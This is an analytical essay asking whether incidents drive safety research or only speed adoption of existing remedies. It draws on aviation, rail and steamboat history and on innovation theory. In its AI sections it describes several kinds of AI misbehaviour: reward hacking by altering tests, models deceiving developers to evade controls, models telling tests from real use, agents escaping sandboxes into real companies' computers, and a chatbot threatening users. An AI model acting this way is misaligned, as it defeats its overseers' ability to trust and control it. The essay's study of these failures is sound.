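# How incidents shape AI safety research, and what prior research they depend on

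## What counts as an incident, a safety method and a research base

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some of this work starts from theory or laboratory tests. Other work starts when a system in use fails, for example by injuring someone or breaking into a computer without authorization, and developers, governments and researchers respond. A failure may lead people to develop new safety methods, or it may mainly push them to adopt methods that earlier research had already produced. The history of aviation and the railways is relevant to this question because both went through many rounds of failure and response long before AI systems were widely used.

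Two American accidents that each killed 25 people show how different the starting points can be. On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, went out of control about 1,000 feet above the ground near Colorado Springs and crashed in a field. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, worked on the case for 21 months, but its report, *United Airlines Flight 585* (1992), has "for undetermined reasons" on its title page. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. In 1996 an Eastwind Airlines crew had trouble controlling a third but landed it safely. In 1999, after what it called "extensive and unprecedented tests" of the unit that moves the rudder, the NTSB finally named a most likely cause for all three events: a valve could jam so that the rudder swung the opposite way from the pilots' command.

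On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train whose engineer had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* lists the lack of positive train control as a contributing cause. This system, which stops a train before it can run a red signal, had by then been on the NTSB's Most Wanted List of safety improvements for 18 years.

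### The terms

An incident is an event in which a system, in use or under test, causes harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. It calls events that could lead to such harm "AI hazards". *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the developers of the largest AI models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or other harm, but the other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if it hurts nobody. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, includes both harms and near misses, according to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Counts from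 these sources are therefore hard to compare, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition also determines which events people recognise as incidents at all.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. Aviation confusingly calls this a "serious incident". *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigators (the BAAI), gives the international definition: circumstances in which an accident nearly occurred. It adds that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. The British wording, in *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident*, requires a "high probability of an accident". The Eastwind flight was a near miss, and it was one of the three events from which investigators worked out the rudder fault. *The safety failures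 we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges companies that deploy AI to learn from near misses too, treating them as data on the health of the whole system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in the design of a reporting system, including how close to harm an event must come before anyone has to report it.

If a model misbehaves in a closed test that researchers built to provoke the behaviour, and no harm could have followed, the result is a research finding, not an incident. Counting such findings as incidents would make it true by definition that incidents produce research.

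A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the jamming valve or a driver who can miss a signal. A safety method is a technique that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or that measures its risk. The definition includes measurement because much AI safety work consists of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, begins its list of priorities with risk assessment, followed by building trustworthy systems. A given method addresses only some harms. Hoffmann observes that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about harm that arises when a system works as intended in the wrong setting.

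The research base is the published knowledge, tools, data and trained people that exist before an incident. Within it, a known remedy is a safety method that someone had described and shown to work before the incident it would have prevented. The definition requires evidence that the method works because an untried proposal may fail in practice.

### Two claims and what they predict

The development claim is that incidents cause people to develop safety methods. The selection claim is that incidents only determine which methods people choose from those that existing research can supply.

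If the development claim holds, the incident usually comes first, followed by research, a working remedy and then general use. There should be little work on the hazard before the incident and more after it. If the selection claim holds, the working remedy predates the incident, sometimes by decades, and the incident speeds up its general adoption. The selection claim also implies that when research has no remedy for a hazard, an incident should lead to restrictions, delay or ineffective measures until the research base catches up.

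If either claim is true, adoption of the remedy should rise sharply after the incident. That rise is therefore not evidence for one claim over the other, although it is what newspapers and official histories record best. The useful evidence is whether anyone had made the remedy work before the harm occurred.

Each claim must be made more precise before it can be tested. In the selection claim, "can supply" can be read too loosely. The engineers who examined the 737 rudder relied on knowledge of hydraulics that was already old in 1991, and if that is enough, every new method is a selection from existing knowledge and no case could count against the claim. The claim is testable only if research must already have supplied a known remedy in the strict sense above. The more than six years between the board's first report on the 1991 crash and its explanation then count against it. The development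 claim is instead hard to confirm, because a remedy that first appears after an incident might have been developed anyway.

Neither claim has to hold everywhere. An incident may determine which problem people work on while the research base determines how far they get, and an organisation's ability to use new knowledge (its "absorptive capacity") may depend on what it already knows. Which claim holds matters for timing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. Some people expect a "warning shot", an AI failure short of catastrophe, to resolve this dilemma. If the selection claim is right, anything a warning shot can achieve beyond restriction depends on research finished beforehand.

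### The four dates

The timeline of a case has four dates: when someone described the hazard, when someone first showed that a remedy worked, when the incident happened, and when the remedy came into general use.

In an invented case, warehouse robots steer by cameras that sometimes fail to register workers in reflective vests. An engineer publishes the fault in 2010. In 2014 a laboratory shows that a second sensor cuts the failures from 40 to 2 per 10,000 encounters. In 2019 a robot kills a worker in a reflective vest, and by 2022 four in five robots have the second sensor. This fits the selection claim, because the remedy was five years old at the time of the death and took three more years to spread. If the fault and the remedy had both been discovered after the death, the case would not fit.

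| Invented case | Hazard | Remedy | Incident | General use | Which claim it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy ready | 2010 | 2014 | 2019 | 2022 | Selection |
| Hazard known, no remedy | 2010 | 2021 | 2019 | 2024 | Development, if the incident started or sped up the work |
| Hazard unknown | 2020 | 2021 | 2019 | 2024 | Development, with a stronger presumption that the incident mattered |

The dates also allow a rough estimate of how much time an incident saved. Suppose that in the version with the remedy ready, the share of robots with the second sensor rose from nothing in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2019, or 4 percentage points a year, and then from 20 to 80 per cent in the three years after the death. At the old pace the share would have reached 80 per cent in 2034, so the incident brought general use forward by 12 years. But adoption often speeds up without an incident. If the pace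 had doubled to 8 points a year from 2019 anyway, the share would have reached 80 per cent in about mid-2026, and the gain would be only four and a half years. The order of events is the same in both calculations, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on what we assume would have happened without the death.

Real cases are harder to date. The date a remedy came into "general use" depends on the threshold chosen. In early 2019 Amtrak, the American passenger railway, had positive train control working on 85 per cent of the route miles of its own track, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), but the country's railways as a whole met their legal deadline only at the end of 2020 (NTSB, 2021). The date of the remedy itself is also hard to fix. The NTSB traces its calls for train control back more than 50 years, but a call for a device does not show that the device works,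 so using the date of the first recommendation can make a remedy look older than it is.

The choice of incident can reverse the result. The board failed to explain the 1991 crash, but its report raised the design of the rudder valve as a safety issue. That description of the hazard came after the 1991 crash but two years before the 1994 crash. Train control raises the same problem over a longer period. It was an old idea in 2008, but the board's first investigation of an accident that train control would have prevented dates from 1969, when two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. Some of what an incident "selects" may be the product of earlier incidents, so a fair test has to follow the whole series.

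### Three kinds of response

People who respond to an incident can adopt a known remedy, start directed research, or restrict or halt the activity.

Chatsworth is an example of adoption. *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, credits the collision with pushing Congress to make positive train control compulsory. Directed research, such as the rudder tests, is work begun to understand harm that has just occurred or to prevent it from happening again. It can produce more than one method. In the rudder case, Boeing redesigned the valve, and airlines gained techniques for pilots to counter a rudder that moves on its own. The NTSB noted that these techniques did not yet exist for the crews of the 1991 and 1994 flights.

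Restriction relies least on the research base, because people can stop using something without knowing how to fix it. After an Amtrak train derailed at speed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three passengers, the NTSB found that the train's Talgo Series VI railcars did not protect their occupants well enough. It recommended that the state's transportation department stop using them as soon as possible. The board also combined restriction with adoption by asking regulators to bar passenger trains from new or upgraded routes until those routes had positive train control.

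The kinds of response need to be considered separately because they provide different evidence for the two claims. Adoption supports the selection claim if the remedy existed before the incident, while directed research supports the development claim only if it produces a method. A halt alone supports neither claim, though it may allow time for research or give a company a reason to fund it.

### Why the question is hard to settle

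People remember the incidents that changed something. They cite the Chatsworth collision because it led to a law, and someone who knew only that case would conclude that a deadly crash brings a remedy within about a dozen years. But the NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that train control would have prevented, and Congress acted 39 years after the earliest of them. A study that started with all 154 would find accidents much less influential than one that started with Chatsworth.

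Records of AI incidents are similarly skewed. The AI Incident Database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. She adds that some harms never take the form of a single event, such as the harm that heavy reliance on AI may do to education. A study that starts from incidents will miss research on such harms.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without an incident. Without Chatsworth, railways might have installed train control by 2020 anyway, or they might still not have it. Researchers can compare organisations that had an accident with similar ones that did not, or extend the trend from before the event, as in the robot example. Each method relies on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, but both are stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone.

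Growing use of a technology can also make incidents and safety papers increase together, even if no incident ever inspired a paper. Hoffmann attributes the recent surge in AI incidents to wider deployment. Wider deployment also brings money, staff and public interest into research on the technology. A convincing study therefore has to account for the amount of use, and preferably show research shifting towards the particular hazard behind an incident.

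### The AI terms

The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines most of the terms needed to discuss AI cases. A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. An AI agent pursues goals over many steps with little or no human oversight. It can use tools, create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, while an agent with access to a computer network can also cause damage directly.

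Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs the developer wants and penalising outputs the developer doesn't want. The reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. For example, if a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests, the model may learn to write better programs, or it may learn to alter the tests. Altering the tests is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task.

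An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model or system can do, how well it does it, or what harm it might cause, before or after release. Developers often evaluate agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits the agent's ability to affect the outside world, for example by blocking most internet access. If an agent gets out of the sandbox and into someone else's computers, the test becomes an incident. Evaluations have also become harder to trust, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

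Many current models write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. These steps can improve accuracy and can indicate how the model reached its result. In the safety method called chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the steps and looks for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to alter the tests in the programming example.

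## Theories of how failures and prior knowledge direct research

Economists have argued since at least the 1960s over what drives invention. On the "demand-pull" view, people invent what others need and will pay for. On the "technology-push" view, inventions follow from advances in science and technology. The dispute bears on AI safety because an incident works like a sudden rise in demand. A safer product is worth more after an accident, but people may not know how to make one.

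### Demand-pull and technology-push

The American economist Jacob Schmookler provided the best-known early evidence for demand-pull. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) compared patents with investment in four American industries, with the fullest data for the railways. Railway share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together for about a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Road transport then drew investors and inventors away from the railways.

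The curves could also match because new inventions caused the investment, so Schmookler checked the timing. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment did. Since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, the inventing itself probably changed direction at about the same time as investment. If each wave of invention had caused the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, but it peaked around 1910. He also found that scientific discoveries had no obvious part in triggering the important inventions in any of the four industries.

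Schmookler still gave knowledge a large role. He held that existing knowledge determines which inventions are conceivable, and many inventions in oil refining and papermaking depended on earlier chemistry. He objected that technology-push doesn't explain why an invention can come long after the knowledge it needs, or why only some possible inventions ever appear. The same gaps occur in safety, where a remedy can go unused for decades and then spread after a particular crash. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since modelled how an accident might raise demand for safer products.

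Later studies of individual products also seemed to favour demand. *An Overview of Innovation* (Kline and Rosenberg, 1986) reports that, in one collection of more than 1,000 successful innovations, almost three-quarters began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a perceived technical opportunity. *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg's review of the evidence, notes that policy discussions relied heavily on such findings. But a collection of successes leaves out every need that nobody knew how to meet, as does a study of rail safety that starts from Chatsworth.

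Kline and Rosenberg held that an innovation must succeed both commercially and technologically. Concorde was brilliant engineering but failed commercially because it burned at least 15 times as much fuel per passenger mile as a Boeing 747. Other innovations are wanted but not yet technically possible. Many machines would work better at temperatures higher than known metals can withstand, and continuous research raises that limit only slowly. Similarly, when everyone wants to remove a hazard but nobody can, the obstacle is technological, and an incident does little to overcome it in the short run.

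The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi combined the two views in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which described technical progress as a product of both economic and technical forces. By "technological paradigm" he meant a field's shared idea of which problems matter and how to solve them. In Barbera-Tomas and De los Reyes-Lopez's (2007) summary of Dosi, demand influences which of several competing paradigms wins and how the winner then develops, but it is not the first cause of technical change. Public alarm about AI agents could in this way shift money from training agents to behave well to restricting their network access, if researchers had already begun work on both. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called economic need a "focusing device". Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* repeats the phrase but warns that a society's choice to focus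 on a problem does not guarantee success in solving it.

This synthesis fits the selection claim well, but perhaps too easily, since almost any history contains some demand and some prior knowledge. Two kinds of evidence would count against it. The first is a serious incident in a field with hardly any relevant research, followed within months by a method that works. Several such cases would suggest that demand can produce knowledge quickly and that earlier research matters less than Dosi thought. The second is known remedies spreading at the same pace before and after incidents, which would mean that demand does not even play a selecting role.

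### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

They began with individuals, who remember new facts by connecting them to things they already know. The more someone knows about a subject, the faster they learn more of it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language. Learning is harder for a firm, because the person who reads about a discovery is often not the person who could use it. Colleagues need enough shared knowledge to understand one another and enough variety in what they know for somebody to see how the discovery could be used. Firms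 acquire much of this ability as a by-product of their own research, so that research both produces new findings and makes them better at using other people's.

Suppose an agent at each of two AI laboratories deletes a customer's files while trying to make a programming test pass. Staff at Lab A have studied reward hacking for two years and immediately recognise the accident as an example of it. Lab B has no such staff, so it treats the accident as an ordinary software fault and blocks the delete command.

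Suppose that a proper remedy depends on eight pieces of knowledge, such as how to record an agent's commands and how to interpret its chain of thought. Lab A has six of them and Lab B has two. Learning gets easier as knowledge builds up, so suppose also that each new piece takes 12 months divided by the number of pieces a lab already has. Lab A then needs 12/6 + 12/7, or about 3.7 months. Lab B needs 12/2 + 12/3 + 12/4 + 12/5 + 12/6 + 12/7, or about 19 months. Lab B lacks three times as many pieces as Lab A but takes about five times as long to learn them. Lab B may also see no reason to start, since it has already blocked the delete command.

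In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer notices the signs that it should invest, and catching up gets more expensive every year. They also predict that firms with little absorptive capacity will mostly react, looking for new methods after failing on some measure such as profit, while firms with more will seek out opportunities without waiting for a failure. This complicates any test of the development claim, because an organisation's safety research may closely follow its accidents only because it had little research to begin with.

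Lab B could try to buy the expertise it lacks, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that new staff and consultants take a long time to become useful, since much of what they need to know concerns the firm itself. This argument is weaker for simple remedies, because they also say that a firm needs no research of its own to use outside knowledge that takes no special expertise. Blocking a command is such a remedy, but interpreting a model's reasoning probably isn't. The theory therefore predicts that after a shared incident, simple remedies should spread everywhere, while difficult ones should be adopted first by organisations that already worked on the problem. If laboratories with no safety research adopted difficult methods as quickly as the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

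AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, an online summary of the original paper, reports that regressions of research spending on industry conditions broadly supported the theory. These regressions tested what makes firms spend on research and did not measure how firms respond to accidents.

### What a failure can teach

The theories so far treat an incident as a reason to look for knowledge. An incident can also be a source of knowledge, and two writers on engineering have argued that it is sometimes the only source.

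Henry Petroski, a civil engineer, argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) that every design is a hypothesis. A collapse shows that something in the designer's calculations was wrong, while a bridge that stands is consistent with the calculations but doesn't show how close it is to falling. A run of successes can even be harmful because it tempts designers to use less material each time. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state followed a long trend towards lighter and more slender decks, and the wind shook the bridge apart in November 1940, four months after it opened.

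That example only partly supports the development claim, as Petroski recognised. The collapse led to a great deal of new work on how wind acts on bridges, but the hazard had been described about a century earlier. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, and later engineers had stopped thinking of those cases as relevant.

The sociologist John Downer gives a reason to doubt that research can always come before failures. In April 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft. Tests had supported engineers' belief that a tear in the skin would stop at the nearest reinforcing strap and release the cabin pressure safely through a small flap. But in this old aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up, and the tear ran past the straps. Downer calls such events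 "epistemic accidents", which happen because a belief was false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it at the time. Testing cannot rule them out, because engineers choose which conditions to test based on beliefs that may also be false.

If Downer is right, some hazards are not discovered until the incident, and the selection claim fails for them. His account would be weaker if investigators regularly found that someone had described the exact fault beforehand. The Aloha accident is a mixed case because Boeing had already told airlines to inspect these joints for cracks, but the engineers did not expect the cracks to make the straps ineffective.

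Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, was much less hopeful about learning from accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island, is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In such systems, several small faults can combine into a disaster. Investigators can reconstruct the combination, but it may never occur again, and the safety device they add afterwards is one more part that can interact with the rest. The Aloha fault was different because every ageing aircraft of similar construction could have had it, so finding it once protected all of them.

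Aviation is the obvious objection to Perrow, since airliners are complex and tightly coupled but have become very safe. His best defence is that aviation has unusually good conditions for learning, because thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly every day. AI developers also get many trials, since copies of one model take part in millions of conversations. But they replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not hold for the next. Evidence that Perrow's limit does not apply to AI would be the same kind of failure becoming steadily rarer across several generations of models, after fixes based on earlier incidents.

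How much an accident teaches also depends on how well people understood the system beforehand. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the Apollo programme with alchemy. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA engineers knew every component and could trace the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable material in the cabin had made the fire far worse. Six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the Moon did so. Alchemists saw colleagues fall ill but did not know which of their substances was poisonous, so they did not know what to correct. On this view, AI developers are closer to the alchemists because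 they train models instead of designing them part by part. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

This is the absorptive capacity argument applied to a whole field, and it separates understanding from ignorance too sharply. The 737 rudder fault puzzled investigators who understood aircraft very well. An AI incident can also be useful before anyone can fully explain it, because it gives researchers a detailed, real failure that they can try to reproduce under controlled conditions and then use to test remedies. The comparison with alchemy would fail if developers could repeatedly trace incidents to a particular feature of training, change it, and show that the behaviour does not return in situations they had not trained for.

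### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a policy of learning from the use of its systems, called iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued for releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and correcting problems as they appear, to avoid having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. It added that gradual release gives the public and governments time to adjust.

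The case for learning from release rests on the limits of laboratory testing, and some of OpenAI's experience supports it. In 2022 the company reported that its first safeguards had reflected the risks that research led it to expect, such as misleading political content, but that actual misuse included problems it had given less weight, such as spam for dubious medical products. Release therefore changed the company's view of the risks. It is less clear that release led to new methods, because filters and account limits were already familiar tools against spam.

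Iterative deployment can only work if early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that small failures will not reliably come before large ones, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Developers also have to correct one system before they release the next, which is hard when competitors are hurrying. Iterative deployment does not address failures that happen before release, such as the 2026 breaches, in which AI agents being tested got into real companies' computers.

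Defenders of the policy can answer that waiting is also dangerous, because if a developer keeps its systems in the laboratory for longer, ordinary users first encounter them when they are more powerful. This is a good argument against a single late release, but a weaker one against a slow release that starts with a few users and leaves a long interval before the next model, since that would still reveal problems.

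Records of when and where problems were found could settle part of the dispute. If most serious problems found after release had already turned up in the developer's own tests or in published papers, the public would have borne the risk for little new knowledge. The policy would also look poor if the same problem kept recurring in new models. Sycophancy is a possible example, since *If Anyone Builds It* counted it as an unsolved problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of users being harmed. But a problem may persist because it is difficult to solve, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a later release would have gone better.

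### Fire alarms and warning shots

People who expect much larger dangers from AI have long wondered what would make others take them seriously. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gave an influential negative answer about AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

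Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate to leave a building that may be on fire less because they doubt the fire than because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because people can always dispute the signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many observers learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they achieved it two years later.

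His evidence is uneven. He cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated that full automation of all occupations was 121 years away, while a random subset, asked instead when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, said 44 years. He takes this as a sign that the respondents gave their answers little thought. But readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had also answered questions about individual occupations, which may have pushed their final estimate later. Another reader observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so training might make people respond even to a fairly arbitrary signal.

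Yudkowsky's argument also concerns how near AGI is, which is a separate question from whether an AI system has hurt someone. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* illustrates the difference with two examples. An AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm, if people had agreed in advance that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. If governments and researchers agreed on such a fire alarm in advance and acted when it came, that would show Yudkowsky was wrong about alarms.

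In the military, a "warning shot" is a shot fired to make someone stop without hitting them. Yudkowsky's essay described a Go program's victories as possible "shots across the bow", and writers on AI risk later used "warning shot" to mean a failure that would change sceptics' minds. It is unclear how many sceptics such a failure must persuade. If it must persuade most of them, almost nothing will qualify, perhaps not even COVID-19 as a warning about worse pandemics.

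In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the idea of a warning shot is confused from the start, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His main example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Anyone already worried about AI could see a warning in it, but others saw a harmless fault that Microsoft would soon patch, and before long people were making jokes and songs about it. Gwern defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens, so people can always reply that nothing bad happened. He adds that early attempts at deception will look clumsy, because a system too weak to do harm is usually too weak to be frightening. He compares this with what happens before industrial accidents, when workers see a fault, suffer no consequences and come to regard the fault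 as normal.

Gwern is right that an event's meaning depends on how people interpret it. But a company or government can avoid the circularity he describes, in which people promise to be convinced by whatever convinces them, by writing down beforehand which events would change its policy. Outsiders can then check whether it keeps its word. His argument is weakest for incidents with victims, which many people do count as warning shots. He would have to concede part of it if people who had dismissed a danger named a test in advance, saw an AI system fail it without causing harm, and then changed their plans.

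Harm does not guarantee agreement either. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies would respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. It also points out that most of the world still placed few limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak. The comparison is imperfect, because the disputed origin gave opponents of new rules an argument they would lack after a clear accident. The book describes the reaction to AI warning signs up to August 2025 as a collective shrug, but developers paused some of their work after the breaches of 2026.

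### Preparing for a crisis

The economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues apply this to AI safety research. They argue that people in a crisis have little time to invent methods and will use whatever is available, so researchers should have good methods ready. This advice is based on the selection claim. It also assumes that a political opportunity, which policy scholars call a "window" opened by a focusing event, may be short.

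Friedman's phrase also covers ideas that are ready and popular with officials but do not address the cause of the crisis. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, organised by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Publishing safety proposals early is therefore not enough unless somebody also tests them.

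MIRI's later position on warning shots is more open than Yudkowsky's 2017 essay may suggest. *If Anyone Builds It* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be warning shots, and urges people to prepare now rather than wait for one. It expects a minor disaster to lead to limits on superintelligence only if people in government are already worried about it. Other recent calls for preparation suggest steps such as deciding in advance how to respond to particular events and explaining the risks to the public before something goes wrong.

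Preparation has a drawback that its supporters sometimes overlook, which is that researchers who expect to benefit from alarm have a reason to exaggerate weak evidence. Each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. Researchers would be less tempted to exaggerate if they committed in advance to what would count as reassuring and what would count as alarming.

The advice would be wrong if people facing a crisis regularly produced effective methods from scratch, since the research could then wait until a crisis. It would also be much weaker if tested remedies usually went unused after a crisis, because the main obstacle would then be cost or political resistance rather than a lack of methods. The long delay in adopting train control suggests that such obstacles can be large.

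## Four cases from the history of safety engineering

People who call for preparing for a crisis assume that what can be done afterwards depends largely on research finished beforehand. We can examine that assumption in four American cases, from the steamboats of the 1820s to the airliners of the 1990s. Three of the cases include several accidents, so we can compare what changed after an accident when no one had a remedy with what changed after a later accident, when someone did.

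### Steamboat boilers

By one historian's estimate, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Congress first took up the problem in 1824, after the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Some members wanted to ban high-pressure boilers, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had almost no information about steam engines or boilers, and the proposal died. That year, a group of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors founded the Franklin Institute to promote applied science.

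Six years later the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute to run experiments. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested boilers and their fittings, and blew some up in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

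Much of the team's achievement was in disproving popular explanations. The experiments showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen. Many people had believed that it did, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. Another theory had held that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler, which gave engineers who believed it a reason not to refill a boiler that was running dry. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

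Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. The "doctor pump", which kept working while the boat was at the dock, remedied the problem and came into wide use in the years just before 1852.

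Crews also needed to know how much water a boiler held, and they usually checked by opening small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights. Bache's team found that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was more reliable. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an online discussion of the finding, a marine engineer explains that it takes experience to tell steam from hot water that turns to steam as it leaves the tap. But ordinary glass clouded under steam, and the tubes became practical only around 1850, about 14 years after the team's finding, when glassmakers, working in an unrelated trade, developed a glass without alkali.

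The law moved slowly too. In 1832 Congress failed to pass a bill that would have introduced federal inspections and required boats to keep their boilers supplied with water during stops. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the country's first federal safety regulation the same year. The act required an inspection every six months but set no standard for it. Boat owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, his only income from the work, and many inspectors barely looked at the boiler. The Franklin Institute's report had influenced the act, but few people on the rivers had read it. Only 500 copies existed, apart from a serial version in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000.

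A second, much stronger act in 1852 created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government, and required a hydrostatic test every year. The inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, so a boiler that worked at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler will usually leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The act also required locked safety valves, an adequate water supply and iron plate stamped with its quality, and it allowed inspectors to license engineers. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the Evans patent safety guard, a device the Treasury introduced, as a failure of "scientific technology".

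Langlois and his co-authors compiled the number of explosions per person-mile, counting both passengers and crew. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.4 in 1853–57. The rate fell by about four-fifths before the stronger act of 1852. In a regression, they found no effect from the 1838 act. For the 1852 act, they estimated a coefficient of −1.049 on the natural logarithm of the explosion rate. This means explosions were roughly 65 per cent less frequent (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35) than expected from the earlier trend, the age of the boats and crowding.

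Some of that drop may be due to the doctor pump and the glass gauge, which spread at about the same time. However, Langlois and colleagues did not find the statistical break when they tested for it at 1848 and 1850. They suggest that federal research, and the spread of its results, may have mattered more than regulation. This is plausible, but they had no measure of who had read the research, so their figures cannot confirm it. They also credit much of the long decline to a series of small improvements by anonymous craftsmen.

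In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1994) used this history to argue that software engineers could learn from how people had introduced earlier technologies that were both useful and dangerous. She thought there had been few computer-related accidents up to then because engineers had been slow to let computers control dangerous equipment, but that this restraint was weakening as the benefits became better known.

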